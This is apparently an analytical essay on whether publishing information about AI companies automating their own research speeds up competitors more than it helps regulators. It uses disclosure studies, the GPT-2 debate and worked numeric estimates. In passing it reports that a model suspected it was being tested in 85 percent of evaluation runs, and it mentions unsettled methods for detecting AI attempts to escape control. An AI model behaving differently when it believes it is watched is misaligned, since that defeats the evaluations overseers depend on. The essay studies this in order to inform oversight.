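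Greater openness between rivals doesn't always slow them down, either. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises, models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Neither company is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, two rational companies will almost certainly stop. If trust is middling, either outcome is possible, and faster news about the rival can at first make things worse. A company that expects to hear quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, the race continues. Stopping becomes the better choice for both only when the news travels faster still.

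### Head starts when progress is fast

Defenders of publication often say that a competitor would have found out in a few weeks anyway, but AI capabilities now improve more in a few weeks than they used to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

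A method that makes research 5 percent faster and arrives 30 days early saves 1.5 days, however fast the field is moving. But the same number of days brings a larger gain in capability when the field is moving quickly. In the METR figures that Clark quotes, the length of tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50 percent success rate rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about six hours in 2025. At that rate, a 30-day lead means being able to do tasks about 20 percent longer. If growth were twice as fast, it would mean tasks more than 40 percent longer.

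But faster progress should also shorten the head start. If every company's research doubles in speed, a rival that would have needed 60 days to find a method will need only 30. Publication then saves the rival 30 days instead of 60, but twice as much progress happens in each day, so the gain in capability is the same as before.

The two effects stop cancelling out if only one company speeds up. Its rivals still need the full 60 days to find its methods, and by then it is much further ahead. Publishing those methods could help the rivals a great deal, but it would advance the frontier only if they overtook the leader or pushed it to work faster. Lawmakers don't speed up either. A law that takes a year to pass still takes a year, so each day that publication saves the companies is a larger share of the time lawmakers have to prepare.

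### Many publications with small effects

A thousand articles might make a difference even if one makes almost none. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" instead of weighing the effect of a single decision to publish.

A single article can make little difference even when many articles together make a large one. Suppose 20 articles explain an idea, and each has a 10 percent chance of persuading a particular company to act on it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If one author decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86.5 percent, because the other 19 articles would probably persuade the company anyway. Each article therefore adds less than one and a half percentage points. Those 20 contributions add up to about 27 points, but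 if nobody had published, the chance would have been 88 points lower.

Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, including the work likely to follow from it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that users could not steer what it wrote, so it would be of little use for automated propaganda. Other researchers soon published models that users could steer better, which anyone assessing GPT-2 alone would have missed.

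One objection to the field-wide rule is that each author controls only their own article. If the other 19 articles will appear anyway, withholding the twentieth prevents 1.4 points of risk rather than 88, and loses whatever good the article would have done.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. An author who wants to predict the effect of one article should use the 1.4 points. The field-wide figure is right for those who can influence many decisions at once, such as a newspaper editor, the head of a research company, or a professional body writing a code of conduct. A famous author falls somewhere in between, because others may follow their example.

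A general rule also helps with the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people know the same dangerous detail, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 percent, and that person is likely to be the one who underestimated the danger the most. Authors can reduce this risk by consulting others who know the detail, and Nonlinear's digest includes advice to seek consensus before publishing. This is practical for a handful of evaluators who have seen a company's private data, but not for everyone who might write about automated AI research.

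It also matters how soon others will publish. Byrnes suggests that a researcher who expects somebody else to publish an idea eventually might leave it alone and work on something else until then. Lewis thinks it is usually better to delay a harmful disclosure as long as possible, unless someone else is certain to make it very soon. People usually offer the belief that others will publish anyway as a reason to publish, but it can equally be a reason to wait.

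### Leake's case for publishing almost nothing

Leake (2024) gives the most sweeping version of the opposing view in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. Leake thinks that building a superintelligence safely is much harder than building one at all, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier problem. In Leake's view, almost any insight about AI is useful for both problems, so publishing one will usually help the people making AI more powerful more than the people trying to make it safe. Leake concludes that researchers should discuss such ideas only in private with people they trust.

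Leake responds to the argument that the information is already out by saying that being public is a matter of degree, and that few people already pay attention to exactly the ideas that would help them most. If a ship has 85 percent sailed, Leake writes, it is better not to bring that up to 87 percent. Leake argues that a warning label doesn't help, because calling a technique frightening still tells readers that it is powerful. Leake also rejects the defense that the effect is tiny, because it is still in the wrong direction.

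One of several objections from readers on the forum was that secrecy could hold back safety research far more than it slows capability work. Suppose ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and the two groups have equal ability. Even if every safety researcher switched to capability work, that work would grow by only 10 percent, whereas safety research would shrink by 50 percent if secrecy made its researchers half as productive.

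Another reader replied that safety research can advance capabilities more than its size would suggest. The example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. It began as safety work and helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. The first reader doubted the example. A few such cases would be enough to change the result of the calculation, but nobody has counted them.

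One reader objected that the field produces far more ideas than anybody can test, so people ignore most of them until strong experimental evidence supports them or a respected researcher endorses them. On this view, the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. The argument weakens Leake's case against publishing speculation, but it strengthens the case for caution about tested results from a leading company.

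Secrecy also harms the people who practise it. Beren argues that researchers who hide an idea never find out that it is old or wrong, and that claiming to have a dangerous secret brings status without risk of contradiction. Herd, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, describes a similar problem in discussions of how AI will develop, where people with better detailed pictures of future progress are less likely to share them, leaving everyone else with an abstract and confused debate.

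Leake's reasons don't fully support the rule. Knowing that publishing does some harm would be enough only if silence had no downsides. Because silence does have downsides, the amount of harm matters, and a reader could agree with Leake that publishing does some harm and still decide to publish. In reply to objections, Leake described the post's purpose more modestly, as getting people to weigh the decision and notice that they might be overestimating the value of publishing.

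Beren's own test for keeping an idea secret is at the other extreme. It requires strong evidence that the idea improves AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference does, works on real systems at scale, isn't already reasonably well known in the field, and offers no particular benefit to safety. Byrnes objects to the requirement that the idea already work, because the first parts of a rocket would have looked useless beside the best aeroplanes but were still steps towards a rocket. Some of the methods that a leading AI company uses to automate research could pass even Beren's strict test, but a newspaper column reporting that the company automates research could not.

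### When the argument holds

The argument that insiders already know is sound if three conditions hold together.

The first condition is that the idea is already widely published in places where the people who might act on it will read it. Nonlinear's digest warns against assuming that something is common knowledge because the author knows it or because anyone could look it up. The basic idea of automated AI research meets this condition for most educated readers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes companies running thousands or millions of AI researchers in parallel, and Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* discusses the dangers of faster progress for a general audience.

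The second condition is that companies state the idea as a goal. A company that has announced a plan to automate its research has made it a priority, and its rivals and investors know that everyone else has heard the announcement. OpenAI meets this condition with its target dates, and the new firms with their stated purposes. Google DeepMind is more guarded, saying only, in the passage Clark quotes, that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.

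The third condition is that something other than knowledge, usually computing power or skill, holds back those who might act. *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who worry about dangerous ideas underrate the routine work of putting a theory into practice. As an example, Nonlinear's digest describes how the US Department of Energy found in the late 1990s that it no longer knew how to make a foam its nuclear warheads needed, because the written instructions were inadequate and the people who had made it were long retired. The department spent nine years and $70 million inventing a substitute.

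This last condition is the least stable, because AI agents that can turn a written method into working code reduce the skill a reader needs, and followers can buy more chips. It also depends on the reader. A start-up without computing power can do little with an article about automated AI research, but an investor who reads it can pay for the chips.

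## What public explanation does for oversight

An article about automated AI research can reach regulators as well as investors. If a regulator then makes companies slow down, the delay offsets some, and possibly all, of the days the article saves. Software is again the closest comparison, because researchers have measured whether software makers fix a flaw sooner once it is public.

### Whether publicity speeds up patches

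Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosing a flaw multiplied the chance that its maker would release a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half. If that chance were 1 percent before disclosure, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

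A later reanalysis, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), is less encouraging. It used the economists' data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and concluded that patches took 35 percent longer under private disclosure, after adjusting for severity, year and type of maker. A revised model put the figure at 63 percent. In a simple plot without these adjustments, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws disclosed only to the maker. The suggested reason was that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix those first.

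The 35 percent figure appears to be in the wrong direction. The model estimates the chance of a patch on a given day, so a positive coefficient means an earlier patch. The coefficient for severe flaws is positive, as expected if makers fix those first. The combined coefficient for private disclosure is also positive, at about 0.3. This means privately reported flaws were about 35 percent more likely to get a patch on any given day, which agrees with the plot.

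The effect also varied by year. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private reports led to patches at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the idea that publicity gets software makers to patch faster. The model explains only about 15 percent of the variation.

The original finding deserves more weight because the economists reported consistent results from a second set of data. But the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose each one, and there is little sign so far that Project Zero's early notices have sped up fixes. Publicity probably makes some software companies act sooner, but how much sooner is uncertain.

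### What would count as a patch

A software maker under public pressure at least knows that it should fix the flaw. Automated AI research has several candidate fixes, and each solves only part of the problem.

| Candidate | What it would change | Who has to act | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties | Officials learn of risks sooner | Lawmakers, then companies | Companies can report a risk and carry on |
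| Outside assessment | Someone independent checks a company's claims | Evaluators, and a company willing to let them in | The company may redact the evidence |
| Agreed limits on pace | Companies automate less of their research, or do it later | Rival companies and several governments | One holdout can undo the agreement |
| Better safety methods | Automated research becomes less dangerous at the same speed | Safety researchers and the companies | Methods that work now may fail on stronger models |

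Only limits on pace directly add days of delay. Better safety methods could prevent a disaster without slowing anyone down, so the formula for net days saved leaves out part of what oversight is for.

A software patch removes a flaw without attackers' cooperation, but most of the possible fixes for automated AI research need the cooperation of the companies doing it, or a law that compels it. Those companies are pursuing a lawful aim that their investors and customers support. A limit on pace would also last only as long as someone enforced it, because the companies would still know how to automate their research. In one way the task is easier than patching software, because a rule would have to reach only a handful of leading companies, though in more than one country, while a patch may have to reach millions of users.

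Some of this work is voluntary so far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, offered to help companies develop safer practices and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a narrower limit than a general slowdown. Governments would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and then give companies incentives to move staff and chips from that research into safety work or into applying existing AI. Fist and Khan also warn that alarm can produce bad policy, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block computing power that could help the economy or solve social problems. A public explanation that frightens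 lawmakers without telling them what to regulate could lead to that kind of law.

### What the GPT-2 debate borrowed from security

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this is how conclusions that made sense for software entered the debate about AI, which is quite different.

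Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. They published the code, and later the full model, because they thought that attackers could build their own version anyway, that defenders would learn from Grover, and that secrecy offers little security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued for openness when he criticised OpenAI on the ground that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

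Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. But a month is enough in software because the maker can usually write a patch in that time, whereas nobody could make the public less willing to believe convincing text that quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many weaknesses that AI exploits are useful habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody wants to remove. Detection is an imperfect substitute. Grover's team filtered the articles it generated through a detector and found that those that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. A forger with the detector could filter articles in the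 same way.

Even in security, some flaws are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its locks and an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, after a delay, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't settle the argument, because the model may have been harmless or the delay may have helped.

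Their conclusion does not carry over directly to automated AI research either. It concerns deliberate misuse, and it leaves out benefits such as civilian control of technology and holding laboratories to account, which are the main reasons to explain automated research publicly. In an appendix they discuss unintended harm, which is closer to the present case because the danger comes from people who neglect a risk while pursuing something else. In such cases, the best remedy may be to repair the technology itself, and a researcher can delay publication until that is done. For automated research, the companies that would learn most from a detailed publication would also have to make the repairs.

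### Christiano's case for sharing measurements

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) gives the most detailed argument for accepting some acceleration in return for better oversight. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote the essay at the request of the center's evaluation team, which later became METR. He wanted evaluators to publish test results, the tasks they used and descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly. He would also have accepted publishing small improvements in agent design if evaluators couldn't separate them from the results.

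Christiano argued that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their own models, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. Even a careful company can fail if, for example, it wrongly believes that a model can't tell a test from real use. That example has become more relevant. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85 percent of test runs.

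He accepted that the same information could speed up progress in two ways. People who had underestimated AI might invest more, and researchers who understood the models' limits might work more effectively. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as these harms. One reason was that people who work with language models already have a good sense of their abilities, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Another was that a few more enthusiasts would add little, because existing ones were already pushing hard and chips and trained staff were scarce.

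His third reason was that some of the time lost now would come back later. Early investment uses up easy improvements, which makes later progress slower. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day would give back half a day later. He also thought that a day near the arrival of dangerous AI was worth about two earlier days for technical safety work, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study, and worth even more for policy. On the technical figures, the loss and the gain cancel out:

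0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

If only a tenth of a day came back, the net loss would be 0.8 days (0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.8).

Both guesses now look less favourable to publication. Christiano chose half a day because companies were spending billions on larger models and, he supposed, only millions on agents. He noted that less of the lost time is regained in areas with heavy investment, and automated research now gets heavy investment. If highly capable AI is close, the days lost to publication today are also the valuable ones. The feedback loop in AI research could also make an early gain grow instead of shrinking. But governments are now deciding what to do, so accurate information may help them more than it would have in 2023.

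Christiano wrote that opponents of sharing had mostly not set out their case explicitly, and he expected Eliezer Yudkowsky to be one of them. Leake later made part of that case, arguing against publishing ideas about AI because nearly any useful insight helps the larger group that is making AI more powerful. Opponents can also point to OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT after a rumour about Anthropic, which suggests that news of a rival's progress affects insiders too. Regulators may also need years to act on a measurement that investors can act on in a week.

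The dispute depends mainly on who changes course when they learn how capable AI is. Christiano's ratio of five to ten is a guess about that. He also helped create the team whose work he was defending, though he says he did so because he already believed in the work. His argument is most convincing for test results that outsiders can't produce themselves, and least convincing for agent improvements published with them.

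### What had followed by late 2026

By late 2026 politicians were discussing automated AI research openly, and at least one law covered part of it. It is much harder to show that public explanation was the reason.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Besides requiring the reports on models in internal use, the law makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice. The new bill drew on the group's public report, which recommended more transparency. Published analysis therefore helped shape the law, but the report dealt with advanced AI in general. We know of no evidence that explanations of automated research led to the rules on internal models, and the law came before Anthropic's detailed figures and METR's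 assessment.

METR, which says its purpose is to inform the public, has published a proposal for telling people more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR is asking for more public explanation, so the proposal isn't evidence that earlier explanation worked.

METR's president made a similar request in September 2026, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But the hearing was about AI agents that had attacked other organisations' computers, so the senators' interest came from those incidents, not from an account of automated research.

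Axios' *First look* reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that included the United States and China. *AI 2027* had given the group an audience, so public explanation probably helped the proposal get attention. However, the people behind the proposal had held similar concerns for years, and proposing a policy doesn't mean governments will adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, thought it worth recommending the right policy even to people who would probably ignore it.

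The clearest case of a published measurement reaching a head of government comes from the United Kingdom. On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee of the House of Commons that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement that would keep people in control and require developers to be open about risks. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute had sent him a letter warning, as quoted by Faisal, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, its evidence included METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

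A number that METR had published 24 days earlier therefore reached the Prime Minister, but it may not have changed what he did. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his view to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. The institute also works with METR and tests companies' models, so it might have learned much the same privately. Burnham had already promised in September to work towards standards for the most capable AI. A recent cyberattack on a government department, which he suspected AI tools had enabled, gave him another reason to act.

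The effect of publication on overseers, as on competitors, depends on what they would have learned without it. If Burnham would have heard the same facts from his advisers, publication did little to inform him. It may still have helped by preparing voters and other politicians for what he said, though nobody has measured that.

On the day of the hearing, the government began explaining automated AI research to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes how AI agents write code and run experiments at AI companies, and warns that faster progress could leave less time to assess risks and test safeguards. It explains the basic idea but provides no usable method. The government had little reason to fear that publishing it would speed up the companies, since they already knew everything in it.

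### How much detail overseers need

The letter to Burnham gives some idea of what a government can use. Apart from the institute's own tests, the evidence that Faisal and ai-monitor report from it is mostly measurements:

| Measurement in the letter | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | Under 1 percent (February 2026) | 26 percent (August 2026) |
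| Agent work directed by an OpenAI researcher in one working day | Half an eight-hour day (start of 2026) | Nearly six eight-hour days |
| Agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform | Not given | About 30,000 |

A minister can see from these figures that automation is advancing quickly and that people can't check all of the agents' work. The figures wouldn't help a competitor work out how to organise 30,000 agents or which experiments succeeded, but they could still draw its attention by making it feel that it is falling behind.

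Headline figures are less useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. A regulator using the same threshold could not tell from the public evidence whether a company had crossed it.

The wording of a summary also matters when a figure is close to a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said only that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so a reader with only that report could not have known how close the company was. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, although Anthropic considered its private estimate of just under two more likely too high than too low.

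Anthropic's previous risk report had a similar problem. Anthropic concluded in it that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026), an outside evaluator, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind the conclusion, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. The public saw only summaries of this evidence, so other specialists could not examine the underlying data and reach their own view.

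Withholding evidence does more harm when experts could reasonably disagree about what it means. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Researchers have not yet settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against.

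Publishing the redacted evidence might not have made METR's estimate more precise, because the evaluators had already seen it and were still uncertain. But it would have let others find mistakes and helped regulators decide what to ask of the next company. Even a parliamentary committee has been unable to do this, because Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted text.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish much more than measurements. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that under the group's plan, anyone could see what any AI researcher sees, including training code, and run the same experiments. Without other restrictions, this would give every competitor the leading company's best methods. To avoid a race, the plan combines openness with a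 treaty under which countries could agree to ban research that looked dangerous. No such treaty limits what readers do with the methods a company or evaluator publishes today.

Regulators can inspect methods and code without the public seeing them, much as a software maker receives the details of a flaw before everyone else. An inspector may need to know exactly how a company supervises its agents to judge whether the supervision works. Voters don't need that detail, but they need some way to tell whether the inspector is competent and independent. Giving several inspectors access to the same evidence would help, because they could publish their disagreements without publishing the evidence.

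Companies could also release sensitive evidence after a delay. Suppose a document reveals a method that would make a rival's research 5 percent faster, and the rival would otherwise find it in a year. Publishing immediately would save the rival about 18 days, but publishing after nine months would save it about four and a half. By then the document would be too old to guide an urgent decision, but other experts could still check whether the evaluators had read the evidence correctly and judge how far to trust their next assessment. Anthropic could set a release date for the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, as Project Zero does for details of software flaws.

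## A worked estimate for three kinds of publication

Putting rough numbers into the two formulas for days saved shows how much the effects of different publications could vary. Case A is a newspaper column explaining that AI companies use AI to do AI research. Case B is an article revealing a method that only one leading company knew. Case C is a release of working code that many followers can use, such as a program that manages a team of research agents. The inputs are illustrative; some are based on evidence and others are guesses.

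| Input | A: the idea | B: a method | C: working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers counted | Leading companies | The company's rivals | Followers |
| Weight in the frontier's pace (w) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance that they lack it (q) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that they use it (r) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gain in pace (g) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Head start in days (h) | 30 | 75 | 120 |
| **Days saved through knowledge** | **0.0005** | **0.66** | **1.7** |

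Case A also has an attention effect. If the column raises research effort by 0.02 percent for a year, and λ is 0.5, it saves

0.5 × 0.0002 × 365 ≈ 0.04 days,

or about 53 minutes. That is roughly 75 times what the column saves through knowledge. Case B saves about 16 hours and Case C about 41. Both would attract attention too, but adding 0.04 days to each would make little difference.

### Where the inputs come from

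In Case A, the 2 percent chance that a leading company lacks the idea is well supported because most of these companies have announced automated research as a goal. The other knowledge inputs are guesses, but even if any one of them were ten times larger, where possible, the knowledge effect would still be far smaller than the attention effect.

In Case B, the rivals' weight of 0.7 is a guess, which leaves 0.3 for the company that already has the method. The 50 percent chance that rivals lack the method is a compromise between two earlier cases, since close rivals reportedly knew the Chinchilla scaling laws but not the method behind o1. The human score of 41 percent on PaperBench loosely supports the 50 percent chance that they use it. The 75 days come from Buck's guess at a different quantity, how far ahead insiders are.

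The 5 percent gain is also a guess, but METR's assessment gives a sense of scale. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has added about 80 percent to the company's old pace. A rival would need 16 methods worth 5 percent each to gain as much, assuming the gains add rather than compound.

The head start is the best-supported estimate in Case C. It matches the four-month lag of open models, although that lag doesn't measure how long a follower would need to write the same code. The 60 percent chance of use is higher than in Case B because code is easier to use than a description. The weight of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 left over in Case A because it covers the weakest of the leading companies as well as the followers. This weight and the 10 percent gain are guesses.

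### How progress responds to research effort

The attention formula needs a value for λ, which is roughly the percentage by which research speeds up when effort rises by 1 percent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates for three fields of AI research and gets 1.4. At that value, doubling effort would make research 2.6 times as fast.

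This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, and a second copy of the same paper adds no value. Trammell made this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The 1.4 is based on estimates by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, who call values above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate λ well on its own. The model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) limits λ to 1 or less.

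Researchers have had more success estimating λ/β, where β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio is roughly the number of times a technology doubles each time research effort doubles. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how many tests they run on proposed changes and how much stronger each accepted change makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports a higher ratio for AI software, adjusted for gains in what AI can do as well as in efficiency.

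| Source | What it covers | Estimate of λ/β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | The US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | About 1 |
| Forethought | AI software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 |

These ratios can't replace λ in the attention formula. The ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.5 or both 1, but the same publicity saves twice as many days when both are 1.

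The ratios are uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research. For the US economy, *Estimating Idea Production* found very weak evidence that the chosen measure of research effort affected productivity. Measuring effort is also getting harder as AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that effort triples each year, but they also quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

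Whether publicity brings in chips as well as people matters more than the choice between these studies. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies goes on compute. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input adds. Extra researchers without extra chips would then have a third of the full effect, and the λ of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would fall to 0.25. Our 0.5 is halfway between those figures and close to Tadepalli's 0.55 for labour.

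### Which inputs can change the ranking

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The original order is C, B, A.

| Input changed | From | To | Days saved in that case | New order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rise in effort | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.9 | C, A, B |
| A: rise in effort | 0.02% | 1% | 1.8 | A, C, B |
| A: λ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 | C, B, A |
| B: head start | 75 days | 365 days | 3.2 | B, C, A |
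| B: chance that rivals lack the method | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | C, A, B |
| C: followers' weight | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | B, C, A |
| C: head start | 120 days | 30 days | 0.4 | B, C, A |

The most important guess in Case A is the 0.02 percent rise in effort, which is small beside the industry's normal growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year, or about 0.02 percent every two hours.

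But 0.02 percent is a lot to attribute to one column. If the field spends $100 billion a year on research, 0.02 percent is $20 million. That is equivalent to a 4 percent chance that the column leads to a new company that spends $500 million in a year, none of it diverted from other AI research. Most columns must have a much smaller chance, so 0.04 days is probably too high for an ordinary one. A column that did lead to such a company would save 0.9 days, more than Case B.

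Case B depends heavily on the head start. The 75 days may be reasonable for the mix of things an insider knows, but a company's research methods could stay secret for a year, and publishing one would then save 3.2 days. Case B overtakes Case C if the head start reaches about 200 days or if the followers' weight is below about 0.11. A weight that low is quite possible when one or two companies are far ahead. We therefore wouldn't rely on code ranking above a leading company's method.

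Case A's last place is more certain. Case B would save less than Case A only if rivals would have found the method themselves within about four days, or were at least 97 percent likely to know it already. The Chinchilla scaling laws may have met the second condition.

### A thousand similar texts

Multiplying Case A by a thousand gives about 37 days. It also implies that a thousand newspaper columns would raise research effort by 20 percent, or $20 billion a year on the same assumed budget.

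Diminishing returns to effort explain little of the exaggeration. With λ at 0.5, 20 percent more effort makes research 9.5 percent faster instead of 10 percent, which lowers the total only to about 35 days. A larger problem is that the columns reach many of the same people, so adding up their effects counts some of the same investors more than once.

Suppose everyone whom such columns could persuade would together add at most 2 percent to research effort, and each column persuades 1 percent of those who remain. The first column adds 0.02 percent, as in Case A. A thousand columns add

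2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) percent,

which is almost exactly 2 percent. They save about 3.65 days, a tenth of what simple multiplication gives. If 300 columns have already appeared, the next one saves only about two and a half minutes. The 2 percent limit is a guess, but there must be a limit somewhere, because investors and chips are finite.

There is also a limit to how much research people can usefully do at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers joined the team, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Standard growth models and the attention formula both leave out this limit.

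Columns could in principle reinforce one another by showing investors that others are interested, but overlap between readers seems more important.

Publishing the same method again adds even less. Once rivals have read about it, further articles can only make them more likely to use it. If repetition raised the chance that they use it from 50 percent to 100 percent, Case B would save 1.3 days, no matter how many articles appeared. A thousand articles about different methods could save far more.

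### When an explanation pays for itself

Some people want more time before AI becomes much more capable. For them, Case A pays for itself if it makes a 90-day slowdown more likely by at least

0.0365 / 90 ≈ 0.0004,

or 0.04 percentage points, which is about one chance in 2,500. Case B would have to raise the chance by about 0.7 points and Case C by about 1.9.

For someone who wants faster progress, the 53 minutes are a benefit, and the column is worth publishing only if it raises the chance of a slowdown by less than 0.04 points.

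The test assumes that the whole frontier slows down. If only one company, with a weight of 0.3, stopped for 90 days, the frontier would lose about 27 days. The column would then have to raise the chance of that stop by about 0.14 points.

A slowdown is a serious proposal. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period and prepare ways to pause particular research work in data centres. But nobody has measured how much one article changes the chance that governments will impose a slowdown. An article could even lower that chance by persuading a government to race against another country.

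The total benefit of many columns should be compared with their total speedup. Suppose a thousand columns together raise the chance of a 90-day slowdown by 10 percentage points, which gives an expected delay of 9 days (0.1 × 90). With the 2 percent limit on added effort, all thousand speed up research by 3.65 days, so they would break even at about 4 points. The average column contributes only 0.01 points, which seems too little to offset the speedup in Case A, but Case A is an estimate for the first column, and later ones add much less because their readers overlap.

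The time lost to a column may also shrink before it matters. If research effort triples each year because companies hire people and buy chips, and λ is 0.5, the field will work through the same ideas about 1.7 times as fast a year from now. A lead of 53 minutes today would then shrink to about 30 minutes. If the growth in effort comes entirely from better AI, the lead stays at 53 minutes, because the better AI also arrives 53 minutes earlier.

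Faster progress doesn't change the break-even point by itself. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. At that speed, the progress gained from a 53-minute lead and the progress lost to a 90-day slowdown would both be ten times what they are today.
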